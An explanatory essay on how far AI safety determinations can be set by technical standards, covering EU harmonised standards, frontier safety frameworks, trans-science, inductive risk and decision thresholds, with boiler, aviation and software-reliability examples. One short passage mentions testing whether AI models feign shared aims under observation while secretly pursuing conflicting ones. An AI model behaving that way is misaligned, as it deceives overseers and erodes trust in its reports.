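# Which AI Safety Questions Can Be Standardized and Which Need Judgment

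## What does it mean to standardize a safety question?

A technical standard is a published document that fixes terms, test methods, performance levels or processes, so that people who never meet can make, test and describe things in the same way. Standards exist for plugs, paper sizes, high chairs and medical devices, and standards bodies are now writing them for artificial intelligence. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of this work consists of deciding whether a particular model could help someone build a weapon, whether testers have searched hard enough for its weaknesses, whether it deceived the people overseeing it, and whether the remaining danger is small enough to accept. Standardizing one of these decisions means writing down in advance how to settle all or part of it. For example, a standard can specify how to measure a force without settling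 how much force is too much.

### Who writes standards, and what gives them force

Electropedia, an online vocabulary for electrical engineers, defines a standard as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use (*standard*, 2013). Consensus and recognition separate a standard from a company's internal manual. Most of the recognised bodies are private. *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) describes them as non-profits that bring together mainly industry members, with some other stakeholders. Most countries have at least one, which represents them in international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have worked together on AI since 2017.

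Industry leadership causes little trouble for compatibility standards. Governments had no strong reason to care whether Blu-ray or HD DVD won the market for discs. Industry leadership is more of a problem for standards that affect safety or rights, partly because outsiders find the work hard to follow. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists as obstacles membership fees, drafts that the public usually cannot see, and finished standards that cost hundreds of pounds to read. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness from the organisations that write the EU's AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

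A standard is not binding on its own, but a buyer can write it into a contract, as governments do when they make conformity a condition of procurement. A certifier can inspect a firm and attest that it conforms, which reassures the firm's customers. Courts may treat a standard as a measure of reasonable conduct, so following it offers some protection against liability. Legislators can also make a standard law, as with the US federal standard for child car seats. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, expects treaties, procurement rules and market pressure to spread AI standards in much the same way, but warns that market pressure alone will not spread standards for fundamental research, which is far removed from any product for sale.

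In the European Union, a harmonised standard is halfway between voluntary and binding. The European Commission requests the standard, and a recognised European body (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) writes it. The Commission checks the text against the law and, if it complies, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Skadden's *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a law firm's briefing, gives children's high chairs as an example. A manufacturer may ignore the standard and show in some other way that its chair is safe. If it follows the standard, it gains a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities must presume that the chair meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission says this "shifts the regulatory burden of proof" onto public authorities.

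The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, uses the same mechanism for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. *Article 40* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) applies the presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", so a provider that follows a standard on record-keeping gains no presumption about cybersecurity. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that a company whose product conforms to the standards would not necessarily escape responsibility if the product later turned out to discriminate.

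Writing these documents has taken longer than the law allowed for. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021, and the Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The two bodies adopted the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October. By then legislators had amended the Act. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), compliance had become more burdensome than expected because standards and national authorities' preparations were late. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for certain high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

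Article 40 also allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, but the standards in preparation deal with high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models have a voluntary code of practice instead. The European Commission has endorsed the code, but following it gives no presumption of conformity.

### Four kinds of standard

Standards bodies classify their documents by what each one specifies. *Types of standards*, from the Croatian standards body HZN, lists terminology, testing and product standards, among others, and Cihon distinguishes product specifications from process specifications. AI safety standards can usefully be divided into terminology, test-method, performance and process standards.

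A terminology standard fixes the meaning of words, so that electricians in two countries, for example, mean the same thing by "earth" or "live". People who agree on a definition can still disagree about how it applies. WMIA's *US/TAG Glossary*, a list of terms for people who work on standards, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". Two engineers can accept that definition and reach different conclusions about whether a machine is safe, because the definition doesn't specify which risks are unacceptable.

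A test-method standard specifies how to carry out a test so that different laboratories get comparable results. Electropedia's entry *testing standard* (2013) mentions sampling, statistical methods and the order of tests as typical contents. The instructions can be very detailed. The US document on child car seats, which also sets requirements for the seats, runs to more than 18,000 words and, as the Ada Lovelace Institute found, specifies that the test dummies' clothes be machine-washed at between 71 and 82 °C. If the state of the fabric affects how a dummy slides against the straps, two laboratories that washed the clothes differently could get different figures for the same seat.

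A performance standard specifies the result a product must achieve and leaves the design to the maker. For example, a high chair might have to stay upright when pushed with a stated force. That force means little without a test method that specifies where to push and for how long. A single published document often contains both the requirement and the test method.

A process standard specifies the steps an organisation must follow, but not the result. For example, restaurant rules require kitchen staff to check the refrigerator at set times, write down the temperature and act when it is too high. An inspector can check the log without testing the food. EN 18286 is a process standard. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it gives providers of AI systems a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. A provider that conforms has shown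 that it runs an orderly set of checks, but not that any given product is accurate or safe.

### Four determinations about AI models

A determination is a finding by an official or a company that something is true, where an action depends on that finding. The four that matter most here concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers of these models set out how they will make such determinations in a frontier safety framework, a published protocol for testing models for severe risks and responding to the results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had such a framework. A California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one.

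Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stated safeguards or limits, such as tighter protection against theft of the model or a halt to its release. One threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To determine whether a particular model has reached that threshold, someone has to define "significantly" in terms of something testers can observe.

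Red-teaming is a search by testers for ways a system fails or can be misused. Testers might spend weeks trying to talk a model into giving instructions that its developer trained it to refuse. The question is whether they have searched enough. This is hard to determine because finding nothing may mean that the system is sound or that the testers looked in the wrong place.

A finding of deception concerns what a model did and why. A false statement may be an error or fiction that a user requested, and neither is what worries developers. METR notes that some frameworks call for testing whether models appear to share their developers' aims under observation while secretly pursuing conflicting ones. A finding of deception affects how far people can trust the model's other answers.

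The determination about acceptable risk concerns residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The frameworks tend to describe the target in general terms. Anthropic's target is to bring risk down to "acceptable levels", and OpenAI's framework makes release depend on risks being "sufficiently" minimised. A developer can argue that it has met such a target with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim rests on smaller claims, each backed by evidence. For instance, a developer might cite test results to support the claim that its model cannot give useful help with a weapon, and cite trials of its filters to support the claim that they would block such help if the tests had missed something.

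### Six steps from question to decision

Each determination has six steps: define the concept, choose a test, run it, state the uncertainty, set a cut-off, and decide. A car crash test is a good example because it looks like pure measurement. Engineers crash a car into a barrier with dummies in the seats, and the car passes or fails.

| Step | In the crash test | Measured or chosen |
|---|---|---|
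| Define the concept | "Protects its occupants" comes to mean keeping certain injuries rare in a certain kind of collision | Chosen |
| Choose a test | A speed, an angle, a barrier and a size of dummy | Chosen, with accident data as a guide |
| Run it | Sensors in the dummy record forces and accelerations | Measured |
| State the uncertainty | Repeated crashes show how far readings scatter; injury research links a dummy's readings to harm in people | Partly measured, partly a matter of expert judgment |
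| Set a cut-off | A highest permitted reading | Chosen |
| Decide | Approve the car, or send it back | Chosen, unless a rule already ties the action to the reading |

The choice of test matters a great deal, because a frontal crash at one speed with one size of dummy is weak evidence about side collisions or passengers of other sizes. Yoo (2026) observes in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* that any test of real-world behaviour covers only a finite number of scenarios, while traffic endlessly produces new combinations. Yoo's example is a standard for automated driving from the engineering association IEEE. Its drafters picked seven common driving scenarios and separated 23 attributes that an inspector can verify from six that only real-world use can demonstrate.

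The limits of measurement are clearest in setting the cut-off. Suppose injury research shows that one chest reading goes with a serious injury in one crash out of twenty, and a higher reading with one in ten. Estimating those rates takes expert judgment, a specialist's estimate of a fact that the available evidence does not settle. Data from more crashes and better dummies would improve the estimates. But picking one in twenty over one in ten is a value judgment, a choice about what matters and how much, and better dummies would not settle it.

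Uncertainty complicates the decision. Suppose the limit is 100 units, a car scores 97, and repeated crashes of the same model vary by about 5 units either way. The score is under the limit, but the next car off the line might well exceed it. A regulator could pass the car, require more crash tests, or require every car to score below 95 so that the doubt counts against the manufacturer. The engineer can report the score and the variation, but these measurements don't determine who should bear the risk.

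Engineers in an ordinary crash laboratory only have to measure and compare, because regulators and committees made the choices behind the test before the car arrived. Standardizing the test meant making those choices in advance and applying them to every car alike, which makes testing fairer and more predictable, provided that the choices were sound. For AI, many of these choices are still open. On robustness, for example, the Ada Lovelace Institute asks how thoroughly to test a system and which situations to prioritize.

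### Three things "can be standardized" may mean

In the strongest sense, standardizing a safety question means setting a threshold in a document, so that anyone with a valid measurement can tell a pass from a fail. This is possible even for contested concepts such as fairness. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb for employment discrimination. Under this rule, a hiring process is suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. People can apply the rule without a complete theory of fairness, though those who hold different theories may think four-fifths is a poor threshold.

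In a weaker sense, a safety question is standardized when a document specifies only the test method. Laboratories then get comparable results from the same model, which is useful, but they may not have agreed on which results are good enough.

In the weakest sense, standardizing a safety question means fixing only the process for answering it. A developer must define a threshold, test against it, record the outcome and have a named person sign it off. Two developers can do all of that faithfully and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

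The rules on capability thresholds that METR quotes are mostly of this last kind. California's law requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, but the developers choose the thresholds themselves. The EU's code of practice is somewhat more demanding, since its signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They still choose where each tier lies, so a company could meet both provisions with a threshold that its closest competitor considers far too high.

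## What makes a question need judgment rather than a fixed test?

Two companies that set different thresholds for the same danger may disagree about what an attacker could do with a given model, or about what a phrase such as "significantly help" means. Even if they agree on both, they may differ over how much danger to accept in exchange for a useful product. More evidence could settle the first disagreement and a clearer definition could settle the second, but neither would settle how much danger to accept.

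### Three sources of judgment

People rely on expert judgment when the facts are uncertain. An engineer estimating how likely an earthquake is to destroy a particular dam can consult records of past earthquakes and tests of the concrete, but nobody has seen that dam go through such an earthquake. Two competent engineers can look at the same records and give different estimates.

Where a concept is vague or contested, people have to interpret it. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) describes a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition software. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the software to compare photographs of members of the US Congress with a set of arrest photographs. It wrongly matched some members, and a disproportionate 40% of them were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the software was unsafe for uses such as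 policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set too low a confidence threshold, which determines how close a match must be for the software to report it. Rerunning the test at Amazon's recommended threshold would probably have produced fewer false matches, but it would not have settled whether the software is safe when users can choose a lower one. Dobbe and colleagues interpret Amazon as considering the uses it had agreed with its customers, and the ACLU as considering everyone whose face the software might scan.

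Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in a later paper of the same title, argue that mathematics alone cannot remove this kind of vagueness. Sometimes people already agree on what is acceptable, and developers only need to find out what that is. In other cases people have not yet agreed, so more data cannot reveal an answer. A committee can still stipulate a definition, such as the four-fifths rule for fairness in hiring.

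A decision requires a value judgment when people weigh its outcomes differently. *Managing Values in Science* (Winsberg, 2024) gives the example of models that projected the effects of public-health measures during the COVID-19 pandemic. The disputes over these models were about how valuable avoiding disease was compared with avoiding other harms, such as lost schooling, rather than whether it was valuable at all. Two people could accept the same forecast of infections and missed lessons and still disagree about closing schools. Winsberg therefore thinks naming a value isn't enough. If the public tells scientists that it cares about the environment, they still need to know how much of other things it would give up.

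### Would the disagreement survive complete evidence?

One way to tell these sources of disagreement apart is to ask whether people would still disagree if they had complete evidence and agreed on a definition. If they would, no technical specification can settle the dispute.

The two engineers would stop arguing if they knew everything about the dam and the ground beneath it. Amazon and the ACLU could agree to call the software safe only if it performs well at the lowest setting a user can choose, and then count the errors. They might still disagree about how many errors to tolerate, and more evidence would not settle that disagreement. Nor would it settle the dispute about schools, since both sides already accept the same forecast.

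The test needs care when the definition decides the outcome. Suppose two companies agree that a model gives "significant help" if it raises a novice's chance of building a weapon by at least ten percentage points. Their findings may then match, but if one company had wanted a limit of two points, it has accepted more danger than it wanted to. Calling that a disagreement about wording would be misleading. One warning sign is that people favour or oppose a definition according to which products it would stop.

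Complete evidence may also be impossible to get. Even when more evidence could in principle reduce a disagreement, the disagreement can last longer than anyone can wait for an answer.

### Trans-science

In *Science and trans-science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg proposed the term "trans-scientific" for questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. Most of his examples are questions of fact.

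The best known example concerns low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, about a two-hundredth as much, would raise the rate by 0.5%. This dose mattered because regulators at the time accepted about that much per year for the public. Weinberg reports that detecting so small a rise would take about eight billion mice at the 95% confidence level, and 195 million even at 60%.

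The experiment needs so many mice because halving the size of the effect roughly quadruples the sample required. Giving each mouse thirty times the dose, to imitate a woman's exposure over her child-bearing years, cuts the number of mice by a factor of several hundred, to about ten million. Researchers would then have to infer the effect on people from the results in mice. If they found no effect, they could conclude only that any effect was probably small, because no finite experiment can prove that something is completely harmless.

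Estimates of how often very rare accidents happen are hard to test directly. Engineers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure by combining the known failure rates of the reactor's parts. If they get one in ten million per reactor per year, checking that figure would mean running about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. The calculation also assumes that the engineers have thought of every way the reactor could fail, which they cannot prove.

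Weinberg used the same term for questions that are hard for other reasons. He thought that a particular person's behaviour was too variable for science to predict, and that choosing between fields of research depended on what is valuable rather than what is true. *Minerva*, which published the essay, also published a letter headed *Science and Trans-Science*, which objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. This distinction matters for technical standards because a committee can leave room for a test that researchers may develop in five years, but it would be pointless to wait for an experiment that settles which research is most worthwhile.

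A large enough experiment would settle the dispute about low-dose radiation, so the dispute is reducible by the test of complete evidence. But nobody will run that experiment, and a regulator who has to set a limit this year must rely on expert judgment.

Weinberg divided such decisions into parts, some of which science could answer. In the debate over supersonic airliners, scientists already agreed that more sunlight causes more skin cancer. The effect of the aircraft's exhaust on the ozone layer was partly a scientific question and partly a trans-scientific one. Whether to build the aircraft was a political choice. He thought a scientist's main duty in these debates was to make clear where the science ended, and he complained that neither side in the radiation dispute had been willing to do so.

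Engineers can sometimes make a trans-scientific question less pressing. When they learned to build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of the permitted radiation, regulators began to lower the limits. Nobody yet knew how harmful the old dose was, but the answer mattered less. Still, such questions were becoming more common. Weinberg's later essay *Science and Its Limits* quotes the American regulator William Ruckelshaus on how public concern had moved from visible problems, such as smog and raw sewage, to largely invisible ones, such as low concentrations of toxic pollutants.

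### The argument from inductive risk

It would be convenient if scientists could establish the facts first and leave values to whoever makes the decision. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot. His argument has five premises:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
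3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
5. How serious a mistake would be is an ethical question.

So scientists make value judgments while doing science, not only when they choose a topic or apply a result. Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some poison with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Most people would want much stronger evidence about the drug. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk."

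Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to earlier stages of research, using studies of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Researchers compare rats given dioxin with rats that were not, and must decide how big a difference in cancer rates to treat as real. The bigger the difference they require, the fewer false alarms they will raise, but the more real harms they will miss. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but even a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

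Values can also matter when researchers record their data. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a dioxin study that became central to regulation. Pathologists examined its rat liver slides three times and counted a different number of tumours each time. The paper industry requested the third examination, in 1990. The seven pathologists used a newer classification meant to make the categories clearer, but they still could not agree and settled the readings by majority vote. Douglas points out that dioxin looks safer if pathologists count doubtful cases as harmless and more dangerous if they count them as cancerous. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after the 1990 reading.

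The usual remedy is to hide each rat's dose from the pathologists. This could not fully work here because the two higher doses caused visible liver damage, and most of the borderline cases were in those groups.

Researchers then had to interpret the results. At the lowest dose, the rats did not have significantly more cancer than the untreated ones. Dioxin could be harmless below some level, or it could have caused an increase too small to detect with 50 rats at each dose. A study of that size could miss an increase of one percentage point, which would matter a great deal in a population of millions. Countries that assumed a safe level set their limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

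In Douglas's view, scientists can use values to help decide how much evidence to demand, but not as evidence. The argument therefore does not allow them to believe whatever would be convenient. Values matter much less when the chance of error is tiny, or when an error would affect nothing outside the research.

### Could scientists just report probabilities?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first premise. He argued that scientists should say how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do.

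His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Always using the stricter requirement does not help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough. If the scientist instead reports the probability that the batch is safe, the doctor and the vet can each use it to decide.

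Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view, and he admitted that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to assign the probabilities.

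Before a scientist reports the probability that dioxin causes cancer, somebody has to decide how to count the borderline slides of rat liver. The official who receives the figure may never learn of that decision, and so cannot adjust for it.

Winsberg doubts that even the scientist could separate the two. He imagines a pedestrian asking an expert on trucks whether it is safe to cross the road. The expert's answer depends on when the truck will arrive and how bad it would be to be hit. Telling the expert to err on the side of safety helps only if the pedestrian says by how much, and a real study involves many such choices. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics had found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Steele argues that, for practical reasons, they cannot give advice without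 making value judgments.

Jeffrey's proposal still has a lot to recommend it, because an official who receives a probability can choose a cut-off openly, and critics can see what it was. The proposal does not remove the earlier choices, but a technical standard can deal with some of them, for instance by requiring pathologists to count every borderline slide as cancerous. Laboratories would then treat doubtful cases more consistently, although they might still disagree about which slides were borderline. The value judgment would remain, but an official could read the standard and allow for it.

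### Where to put the cut-off

Once there is a probability, simple arithmetic gives a cut-off. Suppose an official must decide whether to restrict a product that may be dangerous. Let C be the harm from a needless restriction, and L the extra harm from missing a danger compared with restricting the product in time. A correct decision adds no further harm.

| | The product is dangerous | The product is not dangerous |
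|---|---|---|
| **Restrict it** | 0 | C |
| **Allow it** | L | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the product is dangerous. The expected cost of an action is the cost of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added together. For restricting the product this is (1 − p)C, and for allowing it, pL. Restricting is the better choice when allowing would cost more:

pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, and therefore:

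p > C/(C + L)

If a missed danger is twenty times as bad as a needless restriction, the official should restrict the product when the probability that it is dangerous is above 1/21, or about 4.8%, even if it is probably safe. The cut-off is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and about 1% if a missed danger is a hundred times as bad.

This applies what Jeffrey calls the Bayes criterion, which is to choose the action with the best expected result. The cut-off depends only on the ratio of L to C, so people don't have to put a dollar value on a disaster, but they do have to say how many times worse it is than a needless restriction.

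A technical standard could include this formula, and everyone who entered the same numbers would get the same answer, but the numbers are harder to agree on. Estimating the probability often requires expert judgment, and someone first has to decide what "dangerous" means. The ratio of L to C depends partly on facts, such as how many people an accident would injure, and partly on how much weight to give those injuries compared with the product's benefits.

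People can at least use the formula to identify what they disagree about. Suppose two officials both think there is a 3% chance that a product is dangerous. One allows it because she considers a missed danger twenty times as bad as a needless restriction, while the other restricts it because he considers a missed danger a hundred times as bad. More testing might change both their minds, but it would not reduce the difference between their cut-offs. If they instead agreed on the ratio but estimated the danger at 3% and 8%, looking for better evidence would make sense.

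A committee could settle the ratio in advance by writing 4.8% into a rule. Officials could then apply this risk acceptance criterion without debating values in every case.

Even the formula has reasonable alternatives. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed that when nobody can justify any particular probability, we should choose the action whose worst result is least bad. In the table above, the worst result of restricting is C and the worst result of allowing is L, so an official following this rule would restrict the product whenever L is greater than C, however unlikely the danger. Jeffrey considered this far too cautious as a general policy. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but said nobody had explained when.

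### The case for fixed rules

Simple statistical formulas often predict at least as well as experts, so a question's need for judgment does not by itself justify letting experts decide each case as they see fit. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared the two on matters such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a student would do well in training. In almost all of them, the formula did at least as well as the experts. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such comparisons and found that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate.

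A formula gives the same answer every time it receives the same information, whereas an expert may give different answers on different days. Meehl recognised that formulas can miss something obvious. If a man goes to the cinema every week, a formula will predict that he will go this week too, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will make a better prediction. But experts tend to see such exceptions too often, and they become less accurate when they overrule the formula.

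These findings apply best where there are many past cases with known outcomes. Researchers can build a parole formula from thousands of prisoners' records, but they have no such records for a kind of disaster that has never happened. Even if a formula accurately puts a prisoner's chance of breaking parole at 30%, someone still has to decide whether to release him.

Rules also let outsiders who cannot judge an expert's work check whether the expert followed procedure, an advantage that does not depend on the rules being accurate. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to numbers and fixed procedures when outsiders do not trust their judgment. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences, developed detailed rules for comparing costs and benefits while facing challenges from rival agencies, railways and power companies.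 French state engineers had a more secure position and could rely more on their own discretion. Porter's history explains why people find numbers persuasive, but it does not show that the numbers are right.

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow asked when it is worth deciding things in advance. His "standards" are open-ended legal norms, such as a duty to drive safely, not technical standards. His *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court settles the content of an open-ended norm afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to work out the answer beforehand. An open-ended norm takes more work to use, because people have to guess what a court will decide, and the court has to work out the answer in each case.

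Rules are therefore most worthwhile for situations that come up often and in much the same form. A blood-alcohol limit for drivers is a good example, since the police apply it to large numbers of people. When situations are rare or very different from one another, it may take less work to decide each case as it arises. By this reasoning, a detailed rule suits a test that laboratories run on every new AI model better than a kind of danger that has appeared only once.

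Kaplow also treats timing and how detailed a law should be as separate questions. Lawmakers can write a complicated rule, and a court can apply an open-ended norm in a simple way. The common criticism that rules are crude is therefore unfair when it compares a simple rule with the decision of a court that had time to consider everything.

Even a crude rule can be better than leaving decisions to experts. Suppose the best expert in a field makes the wrong decision in 10% of cases, the average expert in 20%, and a simple rule in 15%. A regulator who can always find the best expert should rely on that expert. But if the regulator can't tell which expert is best, or needs decisions in many places at once, the rule will produce fewer mistakes. A rule also lets people know what to plan for, and gives officials something to point to when a powerful company pressures them. However, a company that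 knows the exact limit can design its product to fall just below it, so the regulator may still want the power to intervene when a product passes the test but looks dangerous.

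## Where have technical standards worked, and where have they stopped short?

Fixed rules suit situations that come up often and in much the same form. They suited steam boilers, which failed more often and in more similar ways than almost any other machine. Engineers found it harder to write safety standards for aircraft, secure computers and self-driving cars because they could measure less of what mattered for safety.

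### Steam boilers

Boilers powered the steamboats and factories of nineteenth-century America, and they regularly blew up. An explosion on the steamboat Sultana in 1865 killed well over a thousand people. By 1900 the country had several hundred boiler explosions a year.

In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, used federal money to investigate the causes of boiler explosions. Some engineers believed that water touching red-hot metal turned into an explosive gas. The Institute's committee tested this and found no such gas. It also measured how heat changed the strength of boiler iron. Later engineers could therefore treat an explosion as a problem of pressure and strength, which they knew how to calculate.

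Steam in a cylindrical boiler pushes its two lengthwise halves apart with a force of P × 2R per inch of length, where P is the pressure and R is the radius. The metal on the two sides holds the halves together with a force of up to 2 × t × S per inch, where t is the thickness of the plate and S is the strength of the steel. The boiler bursts when these forces are equal, at a pressure of tS/R.

In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state soon adopted detailed boiler rules. Other states wrote different ones, so a boiler that was legal in one state could be illegal in the next. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers set up a committee in 1911 to write a common code, which it completed in 1914 and published in 1915. The code used the bursting formula with two changes:

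P = tSE/(RF)

E is the strength of the riveted seam as a fraction of the plate's strength, and F is a factor of safety, which the code set at 5 for new boilers. If a boiler has a radius of 30 inches, half-inch plates, steel that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, and seams 80% as strong as the plate, it should burst at about 730 pounds per square inch. The code allowed it to operate at up to 147.

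The formula came from physics, but the safety factor of 5 was a convention. It allowed for bad steel, corrosion and careless operation, which the committee could not calculate separately. Later committees reduced the factor to 4 and then to 3.5 as materials and inspection improved.

Past explosions also shaped the rules. The Brockton boiler had a lap seam, in which the edges of the plates overlap and a crack can grow out of sight. The code required shells more than 36 inches across to have a joint in which the edges meet and metal straps cover both sides.

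The code left inspectors to judge the condition of each boiler. They had to assess how far rust had weakened a plate, which the drawings could not show. Explosions became much rarer over the following decades, although better steel, welding and the spread of electric motors also helped.

### One in a billion

Aviation regulators set numerical targets for very rare failures. The current US guidance, the Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts failures by how bad their effects would be and gives each class a maximum probability.

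| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

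The last figure applies to each way an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically, rather than to the aircraft as a whole. It comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that faults in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one in ten million for all such faults together. Adding up every possible fault was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one in a billion. European regulators later acknowledged in their guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, that the number 100 was arbitrary.

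The target is strict but not absurd. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that if a critical system only just met the target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Engineers can support such a figure for hardware without waiting for a crash. If a pump fails once in 100,000 hours and a separate backup is equally reliable, both should fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation holds only if the pumps fail independently, so engineers also look for anything that could disable both, such as a fire or a shared power supply.

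The FAA leaves much to judgment. It intends its numerical targets to supplement engineering judgment, and meeting them is not enough if experience shows that a failure can happen. It requires that no single fault be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault. The agency considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by crews or mechanics. It also exempts some evacuation equipment from the targets because too many factors can lead to an evacuation.

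### Why testing cannot show that software meets the target

Software fails when an input exposes a flaw that was there from the start, not because it wears out. A backup copy of the program has the same flaw, so engineers cannot multiply the two copies' failure probabilities as they do for pumps. They could instead test the program long enough to show that it almost never fails.

Suppose testers run a program n times without a failure. Assume that the runs are independent and that each has the same probability p of failing. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this record, set that probability to 5%:

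(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 100 runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on a program's failure rate is about 3%. The program may fail much less often than that, or never, but a program that failed more than 3% of the time would fail at least once in 95% or more of 100-run tests.

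The same formula works for hours of operation. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion hours, testers need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A hundred copies running continuously would take 3,400 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, that also gives three billion hours. For 99% confidence, the table lists 4.6 billion hours.

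In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for a way around the problem. One idea was to record how quickly a program improves as programmers fix its bugs, and to project the trend forward. They tried this with data from a real program and a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. The trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.) The bugs that cause failures most often tend to show up first, so later bugs take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less.

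Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the program runs once a second and each version fails independently once in a million runs, the voting system should fail about once in 100 million hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, the voting system could fail anywhere from never to about once in 100 hours. Measuring how often versions fail together would take as long as the original test.

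The formula also holds only if the future is like the test. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles leap days. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will have run for 35,040 hours without failing by the end of 28 February 2020. The formula would put its failure rate below about one in 12,000 per hour, but the program is certain to fail the next day. They add that any change to the software restarts the count, unless someone can show that the earlier results still apply.

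Engineers can count other evidence, such as a company's good record, but it does not add enough. Littlewood and Strigini showed that somebody who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. People can conclude from such a test that the program will probably last a million hours only if they were nearly convinced of that already. A development method that has succeeded every time also provides limited support, because a company may have used it on only a few similar products.

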